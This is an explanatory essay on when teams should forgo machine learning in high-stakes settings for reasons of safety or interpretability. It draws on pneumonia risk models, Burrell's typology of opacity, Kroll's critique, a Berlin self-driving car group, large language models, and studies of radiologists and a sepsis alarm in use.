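# When to Reject Machine Learning in a High-Stakes Project on Grounds of Safety or Interpretability

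## The decision to use or forgo machine learning

In machine learning, a computer fits a model's numerical settings to data, instead of a person writing the decision rules by hand. Banks use it to score loan applicants, and hospitals use it to estimate which patients are in danger. In a high-stakes project, where errors can cost lives, health, liberty or livelihood, a team may reject a model that performs well because nobody can say what it has learned or show that it is safe enough. Researchers have written far more about the techniques than about this decision. Carbone (2022), in *When not to use machine learning*, called the decision "not something commonly explored", though just as important as knowing how to apply the techniques.

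### How a model learns from examples

Most of the models discussed here come from supervised learning, in which a computer learns from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a pneumonia patient will stay. It has records of four past patients, with two facts (called features) about each: the number of other illnesses and whether the patient was breathing fast.

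| Other illnesses | Fast breathing | Actual days | Fitted days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | yes | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | yes | 12 | 11 |

The model is a formula with three adjustable numbers, called weights: a starting value, the days added for each other illness, and the days added for fast breathing. Training is the search for weights that keep the model's error small. *Supervised Machine Learning II* (Hoey, 2022) sets out the usual measure of error for this type of formula, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the true answers. For these four patients the smallest possible sum is 4, and only one set of weights reaches it: a starting value of 1 day, 2 days per illness, and 6 days for fast breathing. For a new patient with one other illness and fast breathing, the model predicts 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 days.

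People chose the records, the features, the shape of the formula and the measure of error, and the arithmetic then produced the weights, including the six days for fast breathing. The result can look odd, because weights of 2, 1 and 4 would match three of the four patients exactly, yet the procedure selects weights that are a day out for everybody. It does so because it minimizes squared error. Missing the fourth patient by four days gives an error of 16, while missing all four by one day gives a total of 4.

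With three weights, a doctor can read the whole calculation and object to it. That makes it an interpretable model. A neural network passes the features through many layers of sums like this one, with thousands or billions of weights, and a person who reads them all still has little idea what the network will do. Such a model is opaque. (A simple model that its owner keeps secret is opaque as well, at least to outsiders.)

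### A ladder of options

The choice is rarely a plain yes or no. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Mistakes in either direction could harm patients. Admitting a low-risk patient can also be harmful, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia* warns that mortality may be greater among patients who start treatment at home and are later hospitalized.

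A hospital with this problem could do any of the following:

1. Rely on human judgement alone. A doctor examines the patient and decides.
2. Use hand-written rules. The doctor adds up points for a few warning signs and follows a guideline on what the total means.
3. Use an interpretable learned model. A formula with fitted weights estimates the risk of death, and clinicians can read and correct every weight.
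4. Let an opaque model advise. A neural network puts a risk estimate on the doctor's screen, and the doctor remains free to ignore it.
5. Let an opaque model decide within safeguards, which are parts of the system built without learning. The network sorts the patients, but a fixed rule blocks discharge for anyone with signs of sepsis, whatever the network's output.
6. Let an opaque model act alone. The network's output settles who gets a bed.

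The ladder is ordered by how much depends on a calculation that nobody has read, not by danger. Unaided judgement, at the bottom, has its own problems. The same paper on admission criteria cites studies in which hospitalisation rates for pneumonia varied significantly between hospitals and between individual physicians, which suggests that some of the admission decisions were wrong.

Hospitals use hand-written rules every day. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends a score called CURB65 for adults who reach hospital with pneumonia. The patient gets one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, a breathing rate of 30 a minute or more, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. For a score of 0 or 1, the risk of death is below 3% and the guideline usually favours sending the patient home. For a score of 2, the options range from hospital-level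 care at home to a ward bed. For a score of 3 or more, the risk exceeds 15% and the guideline favours admission. Doctors are expected to combine the score with their clinical judgement.

The researchers of the 1990s chose an interpretable learned model, although their neural networks were more accurate. Some evidence also supports software that advises doctors. The review *Non-antimicrobial interventions in recovery from community-acquired pneumonia in adults* describes a trial in 16 American community hospitals, where decision support inside the electronic record was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days, after adjustment. This large effect is evidence for well-placed advice, but the trial does not show whether the advice has to come from an opaque model.

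The hospital can also wait at any step. Waiting is often reasonable because somebody could often collect the missing evidence. *The use of machine learning based models to predict the severity*, a review of models for pneumonia patients, found eleven eligible studies, only one of which included an external validation group. A hospital considering a model from one of the other ten could ask for external validation before deciding.

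### Two grounds for saying no

People who reject a model on grounds of "safety and interpretability" often conflate several concerns, and the research literature does not always separate them. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025), for example, lists transparency, safety, ethics, trust and debugging together as the common motives for interpretability.

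A safety concern is that the model will sometimes make mistakes that harm people. An interpretability concern is that people cannot understand how the model reaches its outputs, which can matter for two different reasons.

One reason to reject a model is that it may hide harm if people cannot interpret it. This concern decided the pneumonia project. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers knew of one dangerous pattern in their data and had several ways to repair it in the neural networks, but they decided against the networks because they could not tell which other patterns needed repair. Opacity here counts as indirect evidence about safety, since researchers cannot repair flaws they cannot detect.

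The other reason is a duty to the person affected. A patient sent home by a hospital, or an applicant refused by a bank, may be owed an explanation even if the model is accurate. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) treats this legal motive separately from safety, and cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a source of a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions.

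In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that reading a model can help where testing does not, because some problems cannot be fully specified. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from measurable uncertainty, such as the error in a missile's estimated position, which engineers can reason about formally. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail, or turn every notion of fairness into a formula. In such cases, an explanation gives a person something to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanation is unnecessary where errors have no significant consequences, or where people have studied the problem so well and used the system for so long that they trust it anyway. They give aircraft collision avoidance as an example of such trust, despite the high stakes.

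Safety and interpretability concerns call for different tests. For a safety concern, the team counts the errors, weighs the harm they cause, and compares the total with what would happen without the model. If the concern is that opacity may hide harm, the team asks what someone who could read the model might find that testing has missed, and a long enough record of safe use can resolve the concern. No such record satisfies a duty to give reasons, because every patient is owed an explanation even if the model is right about 999 in 1,000. Conversely, a points score can let clinicians give every patient an honest reason and still lead them to send the wrong people home.

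Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global interpretability, which is knowing what patterns a model has learned in general, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for one decision. A tool that provides one may be useless for the other. Someone looking for hidden flaws in a model needs global interpretability, while a patient asking about a decision in their own case needs local interpretability.

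### Measuring a model, at home and away

Accuracy is usually reported as a single number, the AUC (area under the curve). Google's *ROC and AUC* explains it as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives risk scores to five patients. The two who later died scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who survived scored 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

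The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83 even though each predicted risk is now half as large. This matters a lot when a doctor acts on the predicted risk itself.

*Improving Discrimination in Predicting Level of Care Needed for Patients* (Katz, Leibner and colleagues, 2025) compared CURB65 with a statistical score fitted to hospital records, across 3,856 pneumonia admissions in Jerusalem. For predicting death in hospital, CURB65 had an AUC of 0.724 and the fitted score 0.846. Much of the difference comes from patients to whom CURB65 gives the same total. Of the 1,681 patients with a total of 2, the fitted score placed 180 in the lowest-risk fifth of all patients and 309 in the highest. The fitted score had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers developed it at the same hospital. In emergency care more widely, *Technological Integration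 in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.93 for AI models on admission and similar outcomes, against 0.72 to 0.80 for conventional triage or clinicians where studies reported them. There were only five such studies, and they differed too much for the reviewers to average their results.

A model can perform worse away from where it was developed because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it is used on. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift as arising over time or between places, and gives the example of a model built on adults and then used on children. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients with certain signs die at one hospital, and a model trained there learns to predict a 10% risk of death for them. Another hospital receives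 sicker patients, and 30 of every 100 with the same recorded signs die there, but the model still predicts 10%. A doctor at the second hospital who sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 15% would send these patients home, even though 30% of them will die.

*Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) tested a pneumonia model from the Mayo Clinic, unchanged, on records from a Boston hospital. The model predicts whether a patient will die or need advanced help with breathing. Its AUC fell only from 0.713 to 0.689, but among high-risk patients it predicted a risk of 40% when the true figure was closer to 70%, an error that the AUC alone would not have revealed. A simple statistical adjustment could correct the predictions, but it required outcomes from the new hospital.

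A model can also perform well on data from the sites it was trained on for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems, but 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training system and 1.2% from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, would give an AUC of 0.861. Neural networks could recognise the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers created a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two training systems, the AUC on new images from those systems rose, but the gain did not carry over to the third.

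Radiology algorithms often perform worse on external data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 such algorithms in which 81% did worse, and nearly a quarter had a drop in AUC of at least 0.1.

### The textbook answer

*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) repeats a checklist for when to use machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, large data sets, and clear feedback and goals, and it should not require long chains of reasoning that depend on common sense. Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit meets these criteria fairly well, yet researchers in the 1990s rejected neural networks for it. The checklist helps a team judge whether machine learning can do a task, but not whether the team should use it.

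In *Deploying AI*, part of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2023) present a decision tree whose first question is whether mistakes can have severe consequences. If they can't, the next question is whether there is abundant data of a uniform kind. If there is, and the cases in use will resemble the training cases, they recommend one of three sorts of machine learning, depending on the type of data. If the cases will differ, they recommend a causal model, which represents what causes what and can allow for changes. If there is little data, they recommend combining it with expert knowledge or, failing that, using a simple model.

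The formula for high-stakes projects is "utility assessment + reliable components + [human-in-the-loop]" (brackets in the original). *Deploying AI*, the book's online chapter at artint.info, expands this into a cost–benefit analysis that covers everyone affected, decisions people can explain and errors they can debug, and a combination of techniques in which each component is well tested.

This advice is sensible but leaves most questions open. No branch of the tree ends with a decision not to build the system. The tree also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be or when the human can be left out. It asks whether cases in use will resemble the training cases only on the low-stakes side, although distribution shift does the most damage on the high-stakes side. The answer to the opening question can also change. In the chapter's example, a diagnostic program that reminds doctors of possibilities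 they may have forgotten can be low-stakes, but it becomes high-stakes once doctors rely on it. A team's place on the ladder therefore partly determines its branch of the tree, and a tool can move from one branch to the other without any change to its code. The tree doesn't seem to be meant as a strict rule, since artint.info's *Exercises* ask students to suggest an application that should not follow its advice.

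A team on a high-stakes project needs to know why a model is opaque, and to whom, because a trade secret and a calculation too complex to follow have different remedies. It should check whether an interpretable model would do the job as well. If it is still considering an opaque model, it has to ask whether post-hoc explanations are faithful enough to rely on. It must work out how much testing would be needed to show that serious errors are rare enough, and whether that much testing is feasible. Safeguards built without machine learning might contain the remaining errors if they can catch them in time. Human decisions can be wrong too, so the team has to compare the model with what people would actually do without it. Finally, the team has to find out whether engineers can fix the problem, since a fixable fault is a better reason to wait than to reject machine learning.

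## Three kinds of opacity and what each implies for the decision

A hospital may be unable to tell how a model reached its output because the vendor keeps the method secret, because nobody on the staff can read code, or because the calculation is too complicated for anyone to follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell separated these cases in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). She was writing about classification systems such as credit scores, fraud detectors and spam filters, which she called opaque because the person who receives a classification rarely has any concrete idea how or why the system arrived at it.

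Her three kinds of opacity are deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and human reasoning. High-dimensional optimisation adjusts thousands or millions of weights at once to minimise error. One system can have all three kinds of opacity, but only the mismatch comes from learning itself.

### Secrecy

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adapts and extends Burrell's scheme and divides secrecy into two kinds. Some people do not know that a system is scoring them, often because the company that runs it serves other businesses and never deals with the public. Others know about the system but cannot find out how it works.

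Firms withhold the details mainly because trade secret law protects a method only while its owner restricts access to it, and because people who know the rules can manipulate their inputs. The worry about manipulation is sometimes overstated. Selbst and Barocas point out that people who change their behaviour to get a better score may acquire the quality the score is meant to predict. A borrower who pays off old debts to raise a credit score, for example, has probably become a safer borrower.

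Secrecy of this kind does not depend on machine learning. A vendor could keep secret a points score that doctors wrote by hand, and patients would know as little about it as about a secret neural network. Burrell proposes disclosure or, where publication would destroy a legitimate commercial interest, inspection by a trusted auditor who keeps the details confidential. Secrecy is therefore a reason to reject a supplier. The hospital can make access a condition of the contract, buy from another vendor, or fit a model to its own records. If the vendor refuses both disclosure and an audit, the hospital should refuse the product, whether it uses machine learning or hand-written rules.

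What the hospital asks to see also matters. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that access to source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. He would ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives the designers considered, why they rejected them, and how anyone knows that the system meets the requirements in practice. This seems right for a pneumonia model. A neural network's weights would give the hospital only a very large table of numbers, but its decision could change if it read in a design document that the developers had left out every patient who went straight to intensive care.

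### Lack of technical skill

Most people cannot read code, so disclosing it does little for them. Selbst and Barocas note that even some training in programming may not be enough. They cite Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who describe the reasoning behind most demands for transparency: people observe a system, gain insight from what they see, and use that insight to hold somebody to account. But observers gain no insight if they cannot tell which parts of what they see matter.

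Burrell's remedy is education, which for a project means training staff or hiring someone who already has the skill. Patients do not have to read the formula themselves if someone competent and independent has read it for them. They already rely on pharmacists and engineers in the same way.

Checking a model sometimes requires knowledge of the subject rather than programming skill. In the three-weight model of hospital stays, a doctor with school arithmetic can check whether six extra days for fast breathing is plausible. A programmer with no medical training could verify every line of the software without being able to judge that figure. A review by programmers alone could therefore miss the kind of pattern that worried the pneumonia researchers in the 1990s.

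Lack of skill does not justify rejecting machine learning, although it can justify waiting. A hospital that has nobody able to check a model, and no money to hire someone who can, should not run the model, but it should not run a complicated hand-written dosing program either.

### Calculations that do not match human reasoning

The mismatch remains even when an expert has access to everything. Burrell demonstrated this with two small programs. The first is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes the brightness of each pixel as input and produces a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The hidden layer between input and output is a row of units, each of which computes its own weighted sum of the pixel values.

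If the images are 20 pixels square and the hidden layer has 25 units, each unit has 400 weights, one for every pixel, and the layer has 10,000. A researcher can draw each unit's weights as a small picture that is dark wherever ink affects the unit most. A person would probably recognise a digit from its parts, such as a horizontal bar or a closed loop, and might expect the pictures to show these parts. Burrell's pictures showed nothing as easy to recognise. Training the network again on the same data also produced a different hidden layer.

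Runs differ because training usually starts from random weights, and many settings of the weights have almost equally low error. Training changes the weights little by little until the error stops falling, so the starting point affects which of these settings it reaches. The order of the units is also arbitrary, because two units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any output. A network with 25 units has more than 10^25 equivalent orderings. Someone who had worked out the role of the seventh unit after one run would have to start again after the next. By contrast, two teams that fit the three-weight model of hospital stays to the same data will get the same formula and can argue about the same six days.

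Burrell's second program is a spam filter. It gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and marks the email as spam if the total is high. The word "our" had a weight of 0.500810, about 270 times the magnitude of the weight for "Nigeria", which was -0.001861 and pushed an email very slightly away from the spam folder. This may seem surprising, given the notorious scams in which a stranger offers a share of a Nigerian fortune. But a filter that counted "Nigeria" heavily towards spam would also penalize honest people writing from Nigeria.

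These numbers show only whether the filter treated the name of the country as a sign of spam. They don't show whether it treated Nigerian correspondents fairly, because it could have penalized other words that they use more often than most people do. They also don't show why "our" matters so much.

Burrell described her exercise as a lightweight code audit, and she is fairly pessimistic about such audits. A learning system's code may be short and clear, and its data may be comprehensible, but the complexity comes from how the two interact. The spam filter's code is the same whether it trains on a bank's email or a university's, so an auditor who reads only the code learns how the weights will be set but not what they are.

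She lists several responses to the mismatch. Developers can simplify the model by removing inputs that contribute little. Auditors can measure the system's results from outside, for example by comparing how it treats different groups, instead of asking why it made each decision. Or an organisation can avoid machine learning "in certain critical domains of application".

Only the mismatch supports that last option, because no contract or training course will remove an opacity that the fitting process creates. Even then, it is a reason to reject machine learning altogether only where no interpretable model can do the job. Pneumonia admissions do not look like such a case, since doctors already describe their patients with a few meaningful facts. Finding pedestrians in a camera image is a better candidate, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

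### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Burrell's two programs pose different problems, which Selbst and Barocas help to separate. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can practically inspect them. They call a model nonintuitive if people can see which statistical relationship it relies on but cannot sensibly explain why it exists. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. That rule is short and clear, but the link between fruit and shoes is baffling.

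Their test of inscrutability is whether a person can run the model in their head, turning inputs into outputs. Four mathematical properties make this easier or harder, and the model of hospital stays is easy on all of them:

- **Linearity.** Each additional illness adds the same two days, whether it is the first or the fifth.
- **Monotonicity.** More illnesses always mean a longer predicted stay, never a shorter one.
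- **Continuity.** A small change in an input never makes the prediction jump. (A yes-or-no fact such as fast breathing has no small changes, so the property applies only to the count of illnesses, and loosely even there.)
- **Dimensionality.** The model has two features, so a doctor can draw the whole thing on a sheet of paper.

The digit recogniser is inscrutable by this test. The spam filter is linear, and each word always pushes the total in the same direction, so the only obstacle is the length of the word list. Anyone can look up the weight for "our", 0.500810, but the weight is nonintuitive because they cannot find a reason for it.

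A team that replaces a neural network with an interpretable model has dealt with inscrutability, but some of the readable weights may still make no sense. According to Selbst and Barocas, these two problems need different responses. People need a description of an inscrutable model's rules, but when the rules are nonintuitive, they need to know why the model has them. The answer often lies outside the model, in records of how the developers built it, which options they rejected and what constrained them.

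A hospital should not reject a model only because one of its weights looks odd, since much of the value of machine learning lies in true patterns that nobody had imagined. Insisting on models of cause and effect would not help much either, because, as Selbst and Barocas point out, real causes, especially of human behaviour, can be just as elaborate and surprising as correlations. In a high-stakes project, though, an odd weight is a good reason to stop and investigate. The team can check whether the pattern also appears at other hospitals, and whether the way staff recorded the data could have produced it. Such checks may find a problem like the one with the X-ray network that could tell which hospital an image came from.

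The distinction also matters for the duty to give reasons. An accurate explanation of why the spam filter blocked a message would be that it contained "our" too often, and few people would accept that as a reason. Lenders that must by law give reasons for refusing credit can have the same problem.

### A self-driving car group that avoided machine learning

A footnote to Burrell's remark about critical domains refers to researchers working on self-driving cars. The example comes from Göde Both, a computer scientist turned ethnographer, who observed a group at the Freie Universität Berlin whose work centred on an experimental car. He had assumed that the car would make extensive use of machine learning because the group belonged to an artificial intelligence department. He was surprised to find that it did not, as he recounts in the first part of *What Drives Research in Self-driving Cars?*,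 a two-part post on CASTAC's anthropology blog.

He had some reason to expect otherwise. Sebastian Thrun, a leading figure behind Google's self-driving car, had told *Wired* that "data can make better rules". A 2011 technology assessment predicted that cars would be more dependable if they learned their behaviour from experience instead of relying on their developers' intuitions.

The second part of Both's *What Drives Research in Self-driving Cars?*, published by CASTAC, describes how researchers would teach a car to detect pedestrians. They drive through real traffic and record video with a fixed camera. A programmer marks regions of the images that contain a pedestrian and collects other images that contain none. The computer then fits a function that reproduces these labels as closely as possible. The resulting classifier determines whether a new region of the video contains a pedestrian,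 and the software draws a box around each one it detects. The article then gives the researchers' three reasons for being reluctant to use this method.

The first was the labour of labelling. One researcher, who had labelled 3,000 pictures of cars alone, called the work "inhumane" and said he would not ask students to do it or hire workers through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The objection is serious but unrelated to opacity, and better tools can reduce the burden. Taegener (2024) worked on that problem in a master's thesis at the same university, *Automated Data Labeling of Driving Recordings for the Use in supervised-learning Applications*, and still described labelling as slow and labour-intensive.

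Another researcher was worried about safety and told Both, "You don't know what it learns." Real traffic would contain situations that the training pictures did not cover, and nobody could predict what the classifier would do in them. It might miss a pedestrian, or falsely detect one and make the car brake hard.

That worry has two parts. One is distribution shift, which can also affect hand-written rules, since programmers cannot foresee every situation. The other is that nobody can read the classifier to predict how it will behave in a new situation. With hand-written rules, a programmer can imagine a case, such as a person carrying a ladder, and trace what the car would do. Opacity makes gaps in the training data more dangerous because it removes one way of finding them before the car encounters them.

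The remaining reason was that a trained classifier can be hard to repair. Roboticists often adjust a program's settings until the robot works, which they consider inelegant but necessary. Changing a trained classifier's settings or training pictures may remove some of the wanted behaviour as well as the unwanted behaviour.

The model of hospital stays shows how this happens. Its prediction for the fourth patient is one day too low. Suppose a doctor wants a better prediction for patients like this one and has the computer count that record three times in training. The error for the fourth patient falls from 1 day to 0.4, but the errors for the other three rise from 1 day to 1.2, and all three weights change. In such a small model, the doctor sees the damage at once. In a large network, the same kind of trade-off involves a huge number of weights, and the team finds the damage only if it happens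 to test the cases that got worse.

The Berlin case is limited evidence about when to reject machine learning. Burrell writes in a footnote that the researchers avoided machine learning "entirely", but in Both's account somebody had labelled 3,000 pictures for a training set. Both called his three answers tentative. The group was also small, shrinking from eight core members to five during his fieldwork, and most of the work he could watch was maintenance and publicity because a large grant had run out. His posts report the reasons people gave but do not compare a learned detector with a hand-programmed one in the same car.

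Still, these researchers had full access to their own code and every relevant skill, so neither secrecy nor lack of training can explain their unease. That leaves the mismatch, which they thought serious enough to affect how they built the car.

The field has since gone the other way. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, from the German applied research organisation Fraunhofer, reports that work on detecting objects in images now focuses on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. It describes a project with 28 partners that aims to make the safety of such systems in cars verifiable. Engineers still share the Berlin researcher's worry but respond to it differently. In a doctoral dissertation on pedestrian detection, Feifel (2025) warns that changes in a car's surroundings can expose weaknesses in its networks and lead to harmful behaviour. He proposes a structured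 safety argument, based on verifiable evidence that the network works correctly. Robotaxis have meanwhile built up a safety record that bears on whether the Berlin group was too cautious.

### Is inscrutability a fallacy?

Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to call systems inscrutable. People build every system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough for that purpose. They must have had grounds for that decision, which others can demand to see. If outsiders cannot find out what a system does or why, he blames the power of the people who control it. Burrell attributes some opacity to complexity, but Kroll replies that complexity is also a choice, and that aviation software is complex yet comes with robust guarantees.

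Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system without reading its calculations. One is to study its design. Aircraft engineers begin with properties that must always hold, for example that when the pilot moves a control, the corresponding surface of the plane moves. From these they derive requirements, such as several motors for each surface in case one fails. They then present a safety case (Kroll calls it an "assurance case") meant to convince a sceptical expert.

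The other way is to study what goes in, what comes out and what happens afterwards. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it and found, without needing to read the formula, that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

Kroll's argument works very well against secrecy. It also shows that people can learn a great deal about an unreadable model from its errors. It is less convincing about the mismatch, because his method needs a specification, and people often turn to machine learning because they don't have one. An engineer can write down what a plane's control surface must do. "Detect every pedestrian" is just as easy to write down, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the only available test is to compare the classifier's output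 with human labels on collected pictures. That test misses the situations nobody collected, which are the ones that worried the Berlin researcher. This is the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. Kroll himself accepts that audits are not certain to uncover how a system works, and that how to test learned models using knowledge of their insides is "far from settled".

Kroll is right, though, that some apparent inscrutability is careless engineering. Burrell's digit recogniser came out differently on its second run, but a programmer who records the random starting weights and controls any other source of chance can reproduce the first run exactly. Kroll considers it malpractice not to make a system reproducible when it should be. Reproducing the network would not make it easier to interpret, but it would let everyone examine the same one.

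Kroll also applies the word "malpractice" to the use of inadequate technology, and he thinks that people who build a system by applying learning techniques to data, without considering what the results should capture, have chosen not to understand it. A hospital that accepted his whole argument could still turn down a neural network, but its reason would be that nobody has shown the network is fit for this use. That is a better reason to record than "it is a black box", because the developer can see from it what evidence would change the decision, and the hospital can apply it equally to a points score or an interpretable model.

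Kroll does not think that an individual right to an explanation remedies opacity, partly because explaining single decisions distracts from the system's effects on whole groups. That may be true of governance in general, but a hospital with a duty to give each patient a reason still has grounds to reject a model whose decisions it cannot explain.

Burrell's later interests are closer to Kroll's emphasis on power. Her profile at Data & Society, a research institute, describes her as thinking about how to protect human control and autonomy, and lists a piece called "Automated Decision-Making as Domination". Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. They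 base this on themes from seven contributions to a journal issue, so it is more an argument than a measurement. If they are right, secrecy affects the research literature as well as individual products. A hospital with full access to a model could still have to judge it using literature that leaves out awkward questions.

### Large language models

Each of Burrell's examples was built for one job and had a short list of possible outputs. Developers train a large language model, which is a neural network, on enormous amounts of text, at first mainly to predict what comes next. Users then apply it to almost anything. Burrell's three kinds of opacity still describe such a model, but the remedies work less well.

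Some developers publish a model's weights, while others keep them secret and let customers use the model only through the company's servers. Publishing the weights does little to resolve the mismatch, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a procedure. A product may also surround the model with search tools, filters and standing instructions from several teams, so no single person may know how the whole system works.

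Opacity that comes from a lack of skill takes a new form with language models, because people can use them without technical training. A doctor who would never try to read a network's weights can ask a chatbot why it recommended admission and get a fluent answer. The doctor may then feel well informed even if the answer doesn't describe what the network did.

Outside audits are harder too. An auditor can check a spam filter by counting the emails in the wrong folder, but for a model that writes discharge summaries, the auditor first has to decide what counts as an error. The model may also respond differently to two wordings of the same request. The developer may even replace the model without changing the product's name, leaving the hospital with one that nobody audited. Kroll's point about reproducibility applies here, since a hospital can demand a fixed version, fixed settings and a complete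 log. A supplier's refusal to provide them is a good reason to choose another supplier.

His larger argument fits these models poorly because it depends on designers who had a purpose in mind and judged their system adequate for it. The developer of a general-purpose model did not build it to decide pneumonia admissions and may have no grounds for calling it fit to do so. The hospital has to make that judgement instead, although it did not design the model and usually cannot see how it was made. It can make the task manageable by testing the model for a narrower purpose, such as drafting letters that a doctor checks against the patient's notes. If it wants the model to decide who goes home, it has to write the specification and collect the evidence itself, without the developer's records or a calculation that anyone can read. Opacity therefore gives the hospital a stronger reason to refuse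 such a model than to refuse a neural network built, documented and tested for pneumonia.

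## How professionals handle opaque models at work

A hospital that accepts an opaque model only as an adviser relies on its doctors and nurses to use the good outputs and catch the bad ones. Several researchers have gone into hospitals, courts and newsrooms to see whether staff do this. Their findings suggest that a practical test is whether the people who receive an output have the time and knowledge to check it.

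### Three radiology departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. One department searched CT scans for lung cancer and another searched mammograms for breast cancer. A third assessed children's "bone age" from hand X-rays, which helps doctors decide whether a slow-growing child needs hormone injections.

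Each department had a neural network that had done well in published tests but didn't explain its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. In all three departments, the two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched. A single extra mark on a scan could count as a difference, so this doesn't mean the tools were usually wrong. The bone-age tool had agreed with specialists on "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of published test cases, but its estimate could differ from a doctor's by a year without changing that classification.

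The lung specialists used a tool that circled possible nodules on the scan, which are small growths that may be cancerous. When a circle surprised them, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and opened the patient's old scans. They could often tell what the circle marked without knowing why the network had drawn it, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. One doctor who found three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Once, when the tool was down, another doctor put the scan aside and phoned a technician before reluctantly writing her report without it.

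Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although what the doctors interrogated was the scan. The network remained as opaque as before.

The breast specialists mostly glanced at their tool's marks and dismissed them. Each specialist evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, at less than three minutes per patient. One extra minute on each patient's marks would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. The tool also gave them little help with their hardest problem, deciding whether an abnormality they had already seen was malignant. The absence of marks could not reassure them either, since one radiologist explained that she could not cancel a biopsy just because the software had found nothing.

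Bone age looked like the easiest case, and the pediatric radiologists had been enthusiastic about the tool. They were used to comparing the X-ray with a textbook that shows one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and nobody could work out how it arrived at the months. When it disagreed with them, they could only recheck the same X-ray against the same textbook. One doctor estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool estimated close to 10. She checked the images again, learned nothing new, and kept her own answer.

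The researchers found no significant differences in seniority or attitudes to AI, so these do not explain the difference between departments. They suggest that doctors will make the effort if the tool reduces their uncertainty, they have time, and they have other rich evidence to compare it with. The lung department did best on all of these conditions, so comparing the three departments cannot show which matters most, but the bone-age case suggests that time alone is not enough.

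Lebovitz and colleagues also argue that when a human reviewer does not engage with a tool, the decision is in effect automated. This is true if the reviewer accepts the tool's outputs without thought, but the breast and bone-age doctors mostly kept their own opinions, so the hospital got unaided judgement with an extra step. A hospital can keep paying for such a tool for years. In 2003 the American government required insurers to reimburse AI tools for breast screening, and clinics bought them widely, so sales are poor evidence that doctors find a tool useful.

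### A sepsis alarm that gives no reasons

Duke University Hospital built an opaque model for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure, and its staff used it. About one in five patients admitted there develop sepsis. An earlier warning system had fired more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the replacement, Sepsis Watch. Every hour, a deep learning model uses each patient's hospital record to estimate their risk of sepsis. If the estimate exceeds 60%, the patient's card turns red on an iPad, and a nurse from the rapid response team phones the emergency doctor in charge, who decides whether to treat.

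The developers made no deliberate effort to explain the sepsis scores. They argue that experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, that the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause, and that doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. The comparison with laboratory tests is only partly convincing, because a blood test measures a defined substance and regulators check that it does so reliably, while sepsis has no agreed definition to check a score against.

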